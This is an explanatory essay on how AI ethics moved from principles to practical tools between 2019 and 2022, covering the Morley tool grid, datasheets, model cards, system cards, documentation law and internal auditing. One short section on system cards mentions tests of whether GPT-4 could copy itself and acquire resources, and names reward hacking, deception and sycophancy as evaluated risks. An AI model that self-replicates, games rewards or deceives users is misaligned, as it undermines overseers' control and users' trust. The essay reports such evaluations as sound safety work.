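# From principles to practice in AI ethics, 2019 to 2022

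## Why AI ethics turned from principles to tools, and the 2019 review that mapped them

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use artificial intelligence. In the second half of the 2010s, most of its public output was principles, meaning general values such as fairness or transparency that AI systems ought to respect, stated without a method for meeting them. Google, Microsoft, a House of Lords committee and a European Commission expert group all issued lists of principles. *Artificial Intelligence*, a worldwide survey of guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The agreement was weaker than those counts suggest,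 because some authors who called for transparency wanted companies to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose that AI was in use.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his Oxford colleague Josh Cowls tried to consolidate the existing lists of AI principles. They sorted 47 principles from six prominent documents under five headings, the first four of which come from medical ethics.

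- Beneficence: AI should do good, for people and for the planet.
- Non-maleficence: it should do no harm, which in the six documents often meant protecting privacy and preventing misuse.
- Autonomy: people should decide which decisions to hand to a machine, and be able to take them back.
- Justice: AI should spread its benefits and not discriminate unfairly.
- Explicability: people should be able to understand how a system works, and someone should be answerable for the way it works.

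Floridi and Cowls worried about a "market for principles" in which organisations shop for the list that suits them. Other critics went further and spoke of ethics washing, meaning claims and gestures that make a firm look more ethical than it is. Principles without methods make this easy, because a company can endorse fairness without anyone being able to check whether it has complied, then cite the endorsement when legislators ask whether a law is needed. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, found the charge hard to dismiss because such declarations gave policymakers a reason not to regulate.

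### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt's main argument is about the principles that AI ethics borrowed from medicine. He argues that principles guide doctors reasonably well because medicine also has common aims, professional norms, proven methods and legal accountability. AI development has little of any of these.

Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and professional codes and regulation turn that aim into a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Employees of a software firm owe their main duty to shareholders, and the firm's interests may conflict with those of the people its sentencing or insurance model scores. Ethical decisions then become a contest between parties, whereas in medicine they are closer to a joint effort. Hospitals also have budgets and drug companies have shareholders, but Mittelstadt argues that both work under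 strict regulation that protects patients from those pressures, while AI firms in 2019 faced only partial equivalents such as data protection law.

Medicine also drew rules from a long record of failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never meet anyone their system harms. They have no comparably rich account of what a good developer does. Without one, "fairness" and "dignity" remain what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people disagree about what the words require, and the disagreement stays hidden until someone has to build a system.

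Putting a principle into practice takes several steps, each of which involves a choice. To make lending fair, for example, a team must first turn the principle into a norm, such as that the model should not disadvantage women. It must then turn the norm into a requirement, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates, which can conflict. Mittelstadt argues that broad agreement on the principle does not support the choice of a particular requirement, so each step needs its own justification. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for this work. Methods for AI did exist by 2019, as he acknowledged, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where there is more time for such questions than in a company with a release date.

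On accountability, Mittelstadt compares programmers with doctors. A doctor can lose the licence to practise and a patient can sue for malpractice, but a programmer expelled from a professional association can go on programming. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest such associations, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of research on conduct at work, which found that a code made no discernible difference on its own and had an effect only where the organisation enforced the code and built it into its culture.

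His remedies included licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits and binding accountability structures. He thought stronger legal mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, though the European Union later moved from guidelines to law. Meanwhile, much of the field worked on methods, which was a reasonable start because researchers can develop those themselves but have no power to create a licensing board. But better methods don't create a duty to the public or the power to punish developers who breach it.

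### A grid of principles and stages

By 2019 there were many AI ethics tools, meaning methods, documents, software or procedures intended to help people apply a principle to a particular system. Few people knew the full range. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) set out to map these tools for developers of machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from data. Two of the four authors worked at Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency that supports start-ups and paid for the study.

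Morley and colleagues had reason to think that developers wanted help. In one survey, 79% of technology workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions. Researchers who interviewed people at five companies found developers who knew that ethics might matter but whose employers gave them no tools for it. Morley and colleagues guessed that researchers had developed such tools but companies had not taken them up.

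The 2019 review maps AI ethics tools on a grid, with Floridi's five principles as rows and seven stages of a project as columns. The stages, adapted from an auditing framework of the UK's data protection regulator, are defining the use case, design, obtaining training and test data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. To decide what belongs in each row, the review breaks the principles into requirements taken from the European Commission's guidelines. Autonomy, for example, becomes human agency and human oversight, and explicability becomes traceability, explainability and interpretability. The review acknowledges that this sorting could look ad hoc, and it leaves open a peer reviewer's question about why the protection of fundamental rights is under beneficence and not under justice.

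To fill the grid, Morley and colleagues searched two databases of research papers, an index of philosophy and Google in February 2019, and followed weekly alerts until mid-July. The search returned over 1,000 results. They checked each for relevance, whether a developer could act on it, and whether it applied across industries, and reviewed 425 sources in all. These sources were publications, including some on ethical theory, so the number of tools is smaller. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) put it at 106 in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*. Morley and colleagues also left out most of the work on statistical definitions of fairness, reasoning that a decade of literature would not fit into one row, so the grid understates what a developer could have found under justice.

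The row for non-maleficence shows how a team might use the grid. While still defining the problem, the team starts from privacy by design, seven rules that include making privacy the default and protecting data for its whole life. At the design stage, it carries out a privacy impact assessment, which goes step by step through what those rules require of the product. When it collects data, it can run a data minimiser, a program that cuts the input down to what the system needs before passing it on. For the building stage, the grid lists a tutorial with code on adversarial robustness, which means training a classifier so that an attacker cannot fool it with small changes to an image or other input. For testing, it lists a method for verifying that an autonomous agent never deliberately chooses an option it has classed as unsafe. For deployment, it lists a toolkit from the AI Now Institute in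 New York, with questions to ask before a public service adopts an automated system. Once the system is running, a structured privacy audit checks it against accepted privacy principles.

This row was meant as an illustration, with one example for each stage, but four of its seven entries concern personal data. A team could use all of them on a diagnostic system and still release one that misses tumours. The grid was for developers, but the entry for deployment is written for policy and legal advocates, who are usually outside the firm.

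### What the grid showed

Non-maleficence was relatively well covered, with tools at every stage. Tools for beneficence were almost all for the planning stages. The largest group of tools addressed explicability at the testing stage, and consisted of methods for explaining a model's output after the fact. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result.

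Morley and colleagues gave two reasons why tools clustered around explicability. Explaining an output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, so it attracts people who solve problems that way. Explicability also seems to serve the other four principles, since a system that people can inspect is easier to hold to account for harm or bias. They accepted the second reason only in part. A statistical explanation of one output does not give the person affected any more control over what a company infers about them. It also does not show why the designers built the system as they did, which an investigator would want to know. They concluded that such tools may be necessary but are not sufficient.

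The review found few tools that helped developers assess a system's effects on individuals, and fewer still that covered its effects on society as a whole. There were almost no tools for the deployment stage. The review used a mortgage example to show why explanation cannot fill that gap. Suppose a lender's system rejects an applicant because of her sex. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. The lender can truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning sex. The lender can choose among many such explanations.

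The review's broadest complaint was that most of the tools were hard to use. The vast majority came with little guidance on how to apply them. When the makers had published code, the documentation was often limited and using it took a lot of skill. This finding comes from a literature review, not trials with developers, so it is weaker evidence than a usability study. Still, the review's argument about the consequences has held up well. If nobody has used a tool in a real project, nobody can say what success would look like, and a manager can't justify spending money on it.

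### Why the authors did not want a checklist

Morley and colleagues warned against treating the grid of 35 boxes as a checklist. They presented the tools as aids to discussion, an idea that comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that norms gain their authority when people with opposing views give reasons, listen, and revise their positions until all can agree. On this view, a tool gives people an occasion for this kind of discussion. A label that lists the contents of a dataset prompts a team to argue about whether it should use the data, and an outside audit gives critics a way to question a design decision and ask for a change.

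They also wanted designers to leave people with choices. In Floridi's example, a speed bump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while a speed camera lets a driver in an emergency decide to speed and pay the fine. Floridi calls the second approach pro-ethical design. They hoped their tools would work the same way on developers, by making them pause and decide. A checklist completed at the start also has a practical defect, because a team can write an ethical commitment into the business case and then remove it in the code before the system goes live.

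The appeal to Habermas has a weakness. His theory requires that everyone concerned take part in the argument, and a development team talking among themselves does not meet that condition, however well a tool prompts them. Morley and colleagues partly saw this, and admitted that the tools might only help the groups with the loudest voices build their own values into the product.

Money was the other difficulty. Each exercise takes time, and any benefit comes later and partly to other people. A company that did every exercise in the grid might put itself at a disadvantage against competitors that did none. The review therefore concluded that firms would need incentives across the whole sector.

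Some of the same researchers later asked practitioners about this in *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 54 survey responses and six interviews. Of the respondents, 91% called ethical design very important, and about a third named extra cost as a drawback. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. Fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had time to think the matter through. The researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the sample probably leans towards people who already care about ethical design. If so, the figures for practice are more informative than the 91%.

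### "Ethics as a service"

By 2021 the group had become more critical of the tools. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) judged almost all of them either too flexible or too strict. A company using a flexible tool can choose whichever interpretation of fairness suits it, which brings back ethics washing. A strict tool imposes one interpretation everywhere, although a hospital and a school may need different ones and societies disagree about what is right.

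They also objected that the tools set standards for other people's systems but had not been tested themselves. Many could diagnose a fault, such as a biased dataset, but offered little help in fixing it. Practitioners also tended to treat the tools as a one-time test. The authors still saw a use for principles, which they compared to a constitution, a document nobody expects to contain the rules for medical appliances.

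They proposed dividing the work between a company and an outside body. The name comes from cloud computing, where "platform as a service" means that a provider runs the underlying machines and software and the customer builds an application on top. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) lists the main components of the ethical version: an independent ethics board with members from several disciplines, an ethical code that the parties write together, and the practitioners who build the system. Morley and colleagues wanted teams to evaluate their work throughout, asking whether they were building the right system, whether they were building it in the right way, and, after release, whether it was still working as it should.

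Digital Catapult already ran something similar for start-ups. Its framework turns the five principles into seven plainer instructions, such as using data responsibly. These lead to questions for the team and then to software, such as code libraries that check data for bias. Members of an independent ethics board discussed the answers with the company. The preprint of *Ethics as a service* (2021) distinguishes its idea from offers by Google and other large firms to audit their customers' AI for ethical integrity, which it describes as technocratic.

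The scheme addresses the complaint about flexibility better than any single tool could, because an outsider is present when the company interprets a principle. It does less about enforcement, because Digital Catapult only encouraged start-ups to return to the framework at each stage, which is weaker than the sanctions Mittelstadt had in mind.

### Whether anyone has tested the tools

As the number of tools grew, so did doubts about their effect. Hladikova and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2025 and saw little sign that principles or tools had changed what developers do. They blamed language that was too general for any particular industry. They updated the Morley grid by removing tools that were no longer available and adding a section for self-driving cars, then sent a survey about it to 40 companies in that business. The nine people who responded found the tool relatable but still too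 high-level, and asked for precise instructions and examples. That is too few responses to settle much, but their request is similar to the complaint about usability in 2019.

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in a larger review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They started with 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools, which they classified by project stage and intended users. The tools again covered these categories unevenly. The table gives shares of the tools for which they found some evidence of validation; one tool can count in several rows.

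| What the tool addresses | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Monitoring after release | 26.8% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Deciding whether to build the system at all | 17.1% |
| Developers | 78.0% |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% |
| End users | 11.0% |
| Affected communities | 9.8% |

This matches the 2019 review, which listed few tools for deployment, and adds that the tools are mostly written for engineers. It cannot show whether tools still cluster around explanation, because Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools that consist of a single explanation method. It also does not quite match the 2019 findings on the planning stage, where Morley and colleagues found most of the tools for beneficence.

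Only 82 of the 226 tools, or 36.3%, had any evidence of validation, although Kuehnert and colleagues accepted even weak evidence. A tool could qualify through a pilot in a real organisation, a test of its code, or a hypothetical case study in which its makers imagined how someone would use it. A hypothetical case study can show that a tool is intelligible, but not that using it made an AI system fairer or safer. The count was strict in one respect, because the reviewers looked only at each tool's own documentation and ignored later studies by other researchers. They reasoned that a busy company is unlikely to look for evidence that the tool's makers do not mention. Even model cards, the short documents that report how a trained model performs and that became one of the most prominent tools of the period, counted as validated based on two hypothetical case studies.

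## Datasheets and model cards

Model cards grew out of the datasheet, a slightly older proposal for documenting datasets rather than models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In 2018, a developer who downloaded a collection of face photographs had no standard place to look up whose faces it contained, how the collectors had obtained the photographs or what uses they had intended.

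In a January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues described the standards behind datasheets for electronic components. The International Electrotechnical Commission, drawing on nearly 20,000 experts, specifies how manufacturers should make and test each part. Machine learning adopted datasheets without such standards, so a datasheet for a dataset records whatever its authors know and choose to disclose. In the same draft, Gebru and colleagues warned readers not to treat one as proof of what a dataset contains.

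The final version, published in a journal in 2021, has 50 questions in seven groups, not counting the invitation to add comments at the end of each group.

| Group | One of its questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset? |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger, and is the sample representative? |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent? |
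| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
| Distribution | Do export controls or other regulations apply? |
| Maintenance | Will the creators correct errors, and how will users hear about it? |

Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. They also reworded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers. Many still begin with a yes-or-no question, followed by a request for details. For example, a dataset creator who answers that people consented should explain how and reproduce the exact language they agreed to. On lawyers' advice, the researchers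 replaced questions about compliance with factual questions whose answers someone else could use to judge compliance.

Gebru and colleagues advised against automating the creation of datasheets, because the main purpose of the process for a dataset's creators is to make them reflect. They recommended reading many of the questions before collecting any data, when a team can still change its plans. Software could fill in some answers afterwards, such as the number of records, which might help the dataset's users but would not improve the creators' judgement.

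"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges the limits of its proposal. A datasheet takes time to create, and dataset creators cannot foresee every use of their data. Finding bias often requires labels for race or gender, which creators may not have, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

### Whether engineers notice more with a datasheet

The best evidence on datasheets concerns the people who read them. For a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers a task with several ethical problems built in. The experiment was also published as a journal article in 2021. In the task, a chain of jewellery stores wanted software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and flag suspicious behaviour. The training data consisted of 171 photographs, of which 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Boyd also gave a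 datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. All the engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while working out a plan, and Boyd asked only afterwards whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is large, but the groups are so small that chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets about 15% of the time even if they had no effect. The detail of the sessions is more persuasive than the count. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Another engineer joked through much of the document, asking "do I care?", then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

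By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 engineers had named an ethical issue. The other engineer had a datasheet but never opened it. Most of these engineers therefore already knew enough to spot a problem, and the datasheet seems to have prompted them to think of it.

Two features of the experiment probably helped. Boyd disclosed in the datasheet that the photographs came from a heavily male and white source, and a company documenting its own data may be less candid. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was on many people's minds. The task ended with a plan, so the experiment can't show whether a datasheet changes the system that someone then builds.

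*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes a study in which 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from the datasheet. The researchers found that existing documentation was largely ad hoc and that practitioners wanted something they could adapt to their own context.

### Model cards and the errors that an average hides

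Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages for trained models. Most of them worked at Google, and they presented the proposal at a conference in January 2019. A model card has nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is and what type.
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope.
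3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
5. Evaluation data.
6. Training data, as far as the developer can disclose it.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the chosen factors.
8. Ethical considerations, such as sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them.
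9. Caveats and recommendations.

The most distinctive part of a model card is disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for different groups. Suppose a model gets 2% of cases wrong in a group of 900 people and 20% in a group of 100. It makes 18 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. A buyer who sees only the overall rate will think the model is accurate, although the smaller group is a tenth of the people and has more than half of the errors.

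Even separate figures can hide disparities if they cover one characteristic at a time. For example, a model might have an error rate of 18% for younger women and older men, and 2% for younger men and older women. If the four groups are equal in size, the error rate averages 10% for women, men, the young and the old, so tables by sex and by age would show no disparity. An intersectional evaluation would reveal it by reporting the error rate for each combination of sex and age.

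Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that because the company hired women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. But it hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory, which left no job for a Black woman such as the plaintiff, Emma DeGraffenreid.

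Splitting the data makes the estimated error rates less precise. Twenty errors among 100 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 28%, and each further split widens the range. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to report confidence intervals where they could.

The first worked example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The four error rates on the card fall between 4% and 14%, but they vary by group. The false discovery rate, meaning the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the classifier missed more of their smiles. The card includes a warning against using the model to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only appearance. According to the card,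 the dataset also had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier research had found disproportionate errors in those categories.

The other example is a classifier from Perspective API, a service for moderating online comments. The classifier estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Mitchell and colleagues tested two versions on artificial sentences that differed only in a term such as "gay" or "lesbian". Version 1 performed badly on several of these terms, and version 5 performed much more evenly. Users had already found the fault in version 1, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested that routine model cards might help developers catch such faults earlier.

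"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It said that cards were unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading ones, and recommended third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside them.

### How the cards spread and what developers left out

Large companies quickly adopted both documents, at least in part. By January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets inside product teams, and Google had released a shorter "data card" with a public collection of images. Google, Nvidia and Salesforce later published model cards for some of their models. Model cards spread most widely through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It displays each model's README, the file of notes that usually accompanies software, under the label "Model Card". Hugging Face published guidance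 on writing good model cards but did not check their contents.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) turned the 2019 proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 132 documents: 50 from popular models on Hugging Face, 24 cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub README files that did not mention model cards. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue, and fewer than 10% gave a measurement of one.

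The Hugging Face documents were on average no fuller than ordinary README files, so calling them model cards had evidently done little to change their contents. Companies, and developers who chose to write a model card on GitHub, produced fuller documentation, perhaps because they had their own reasons to write it.

These figures are generous, since Bhat and colleagues checked only whether information was present. On ethics, one company wrote in its card that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. But nobody can compare error rates between groups without having such data, at least for testing. Nvidia included a more useful entry in its card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces, warning that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden, and in dim light.

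Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used software to analyse every card on Hugging Face, searching for keywords that mark each section. On 1 October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so a typical user would have found some documentation.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
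|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers who reported results tended to give one figure for a whole test set. The term "model card" had spread largely without disaggregated evaluation, the central idea of the 2019 proposal. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

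Tools that build a model and write part of its card generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because it makes carbon emissions visible. Automation seems right for a quantity a program can measure, but it can't replace the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted to protect.

### Attempts to improve the cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The researchers measured the change in average weekly downloads from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after. They then subtracted the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, which removes any trend that affected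 all the models.

Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. They suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload and should have affected the comparison models as well. In any case, downloads measure popularity, and model cards are meant partly to put some people off, so a warning that worked would reduce downloads.

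Bhat and colleagues took an approach closer to Boyd's. They built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card next to the code while a data scientist is working, with a short description of each section and links to good examples. They randomly divided 16 data scientists, all of whom knew about the model card proposal, into two groups of eight and gave both groups the same flawed card to improve. Three of the eight who used the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the other eight did. A session of about an hour with 16 people is slight evidence, but it agrees with Boyd's finding that a prompt during the work can lead people to raise issues they would otherwise pass over.

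Similar gaps remained in late 2025. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards and found model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in more than 90% of them. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% bias and fairness, often superficially. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The figure for evaluation metrics is not comparable with the 15.4% for 2022, because Mamirov and colleagues picked a varied sample and counted even brief mentions. They also found information about usage under 97 different headings, which makes models hard to compare.

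### From model cards to system cards

The companies that build the most capable models now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. OpenAI named model cards as an inspiration for its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023. The card reported tests by more than 50 outside experts. In one, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, assessed whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Researchers worried about loss of control were now using a format that had come from work on unequal error rates.

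Mamirov and colleagues compared documents from five leading developers and judged Anthropic's for Claude 4.5, published in 2025, the most detailed at the level of the whole system. It keeps the 2019 card's basic purpose of telling outsiders what a model can do and how its makers tested it. The material that Mitchell and colleagues put under ethical considerations has expanded greatly. The Claude document covers risks from the model acting as an agent, simulated cyberattacks, and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). It also covers interpretability studies and the model's possible welfare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports on biological risk, deception, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 2019 prompts covered how using a model might harm people, but not what a model might do against the wishes of its users or developers.

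Error rates for different groups of people are no longer central to model documentation. Mamirov and colleagues built a scorecard from current documents, EU rules and an academic transparency index. It gives 45 of 100 points to critical risks and safety evaluation together, but only three to fairness and bias. Its example for fairness and bias is BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes, not whether the model works equally well for everyone who uses it.

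A practical reason for the change is that a general-purpose model has no single task and no fixed population of users. A smile detector, by contrast, has one task, so its errors are easy to count for each group. Developers of general-purpose models could still compare, for instance, the quality of answers to medical questions written in different dialects.

Mamirov and colleagues used the scorecard to rate 50 models. Three language models voted on whether public documents covered each topic in detail, briefly or not at all. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gap was in deception, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. A company can score highly by writing about a risk, even if its tests were poor or the results worrying.

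### Legal duties to document models

Model cards began as a voluntary practice, but some documentation is now compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, pass some of it to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for the first two duties. The form covers details such as architecture, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. Regulators can request it, but companies do not have to publish it, so its intended readers differ from those of the 2019 model card.

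For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Annex IV of the Act comes closer to the original idea. It requires providers to document a system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used, which amounts to disaggregated evaluation. Under an amendment that *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, these duties will apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for some products.

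California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new model, which can be part of a system card or model card. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Most cards on Hugging Face remain voluntary, partly because the EU exempts many open-source models from its documentation requirements.

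## Auditing AI systems inside the company that builds them

A datasheet or model card is only as reliable as the people who fill it in, so some of the researchers who proposed these documents also wanted a way to check the systems described in them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes a procedure for internal audits, in which a dedicated team of employees checks a system against stated requirements while their colleagues are still building it. Its nine authors include Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the datasheet and model card papers respectively. Eight of the nine worked at Google, and the other, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which Google is a partner.

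An internal audit checks a product against the company's own AI principles. Raji and colleagues accepted the complaint that these principles are vague, but in 2020 there were no agreed standards to use instead. With an audit, someone at least has to answer whether a particular product meets the company's published commitment to fairness.

Raji and colleagues argue for auditing inside the company mainly because employees have more access. Outsiders can expose serious faults, as Gebru and a colleague did in 2018 when they found that commercial face analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders can usually study only a system's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. They also tend to begin after release, when the system has already affected people. Employees can examine everything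 before then, and can advise the company to abandon the project. Raji and colleagues wanted this work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike the usual practice of AI teams.

### Lessons from aircraft, medical devices and finance

Raji and colleagues borrowed failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace. Engineers list the ways a design could fail and what each failure would cause, then deal with the most serious risks before anyone uses the product. The method can also cover ethical failures, such as a model that works badly for older people. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA for ethical risks in large-scale AI products. They credited aviation's record of about one commercial accident per two million flights to manufacturers, airlines and regulators working together, and cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reminder that even an industry with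 this record can fail.

The design history file comes from the medical device industry. American law requires manufacturers to document each stage of a device's development. The file holds the evidence that they did so and a risk analysis that they must keep up to date. How much control a device needs depends on its intended use, so a brain implant needs far more than a tongue depressor. An algorithm that recognises cats might similarly need much closer checking if a hospital used it to recognise tumours.

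Financial auditing was a model for access, since internal auditors can typically see any record and question anyone in the organisation. It was also a warning about delay, because auditors kept checking by hand, working "around the computer", when companies automated their accounts in the 1950s. They began to audit the automated systems directly only after scandals in the 1970s.

Raji and colleagues acknowledged that all three comparisons are limited. Aircraft and device makers write down their requirements and then test against them, but AI teams work in fast cycles, often without written requirements. A change to one data source can also alter the whole model's behaviour. An auditor may therefore have to reconstruct the documentation before checking the system against it.

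### Five stages and two imaginary clients

The framework is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is simply a document.

| Stage | What it produces | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and a statement of the principles that apply | Product and engineering teams |
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use, and a social impact assessment | Auditors |
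| Mapping | Map of the people and components involved, interview findings and a first FMEA | Auditors, from interviews and existing records |
| Artifact collection | Model cards and datasheets | Product and engineering teams |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of the documents that should exist | Auditors |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail, and a chart that ranks ethical risks by likelihood and severity | Auditors |
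| Reflection | Plan for reducing the risks | Auditors and engineers together |
| Reflection | Summary report, based on a design history file that gathers all the other documents | Auditors |

Raji and colleagues illustrated the stages with a fictional consultancy and two fictional clients. One client wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors find few risks beyond inconvenience and some customers feeling excluded. During mapping, they identify who might be excluded, since the detector is likely to fail more often for autistic people and for people whose culture expects a serious face in a photograph. They then learn from the model card that it is a mistake to treat a smile as a sign of happiness, and from the datasheet that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger.

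In testing, the auditors try to confuse the detector with specially designed images. They find that it works less well for groups with few photographs in the data, which threatens the consultancy's fairness principle. Pictures of faces are also biometric data, which raises a privacy risk. The auditors and engineers could respond by retraining the model on more varied faces, leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and telling customers how the booth stores their pictures, after which the project can go ahead.

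The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to some that public agencies have used. The auditors know from the start that a bad model could contribute to a child's death or the needless break-up of a family. The FMEA distinguishes false alarms, which overwhelm staff and may split up families that could have recovered, from missed cases, which may leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues regarded the balance between these errors as a question of values, which a test cannot settle until the organisation has stated its own. In testing, the auditors run a range of family profiles through the model to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. After reflection, the consultancy may pause or cancel the project, partly because its team may be unable to make the tool safe enough.

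The examples show that the same procedure can lead to different decisions, but Raji and colleagues invented both the clients and the outcomes. They also left open the hardest practical question, which is how small the gap in error rates between groups must be before engineers can release a model. Safety engineers set a threshold for tolerable risk, and Raji and colleagues hoped that ethics might develop something similar. Until then, an auditor has to choose a requirement that the principle doesn't specify, which is the difficulty Mittelstadt had described a year earlier. The framework also doesn't cover how a company should decide which systems to audit.

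### Whether employees can audit their employer

Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are checking. They asked auditors to stay alert to their own biases and their employer's, so that audits would not become a way of managing the company's reputation. They also argued that a fixed, published procedure makes a result harder to dismiss, citing surveys in which companies were more willing to respect tax audits that followed an established method. The comparison is weak, since a tax inspector works for the state and has legal powers. Their stronger argument was that internal audits should be one check among several and should produce documents that outside auditors can use.

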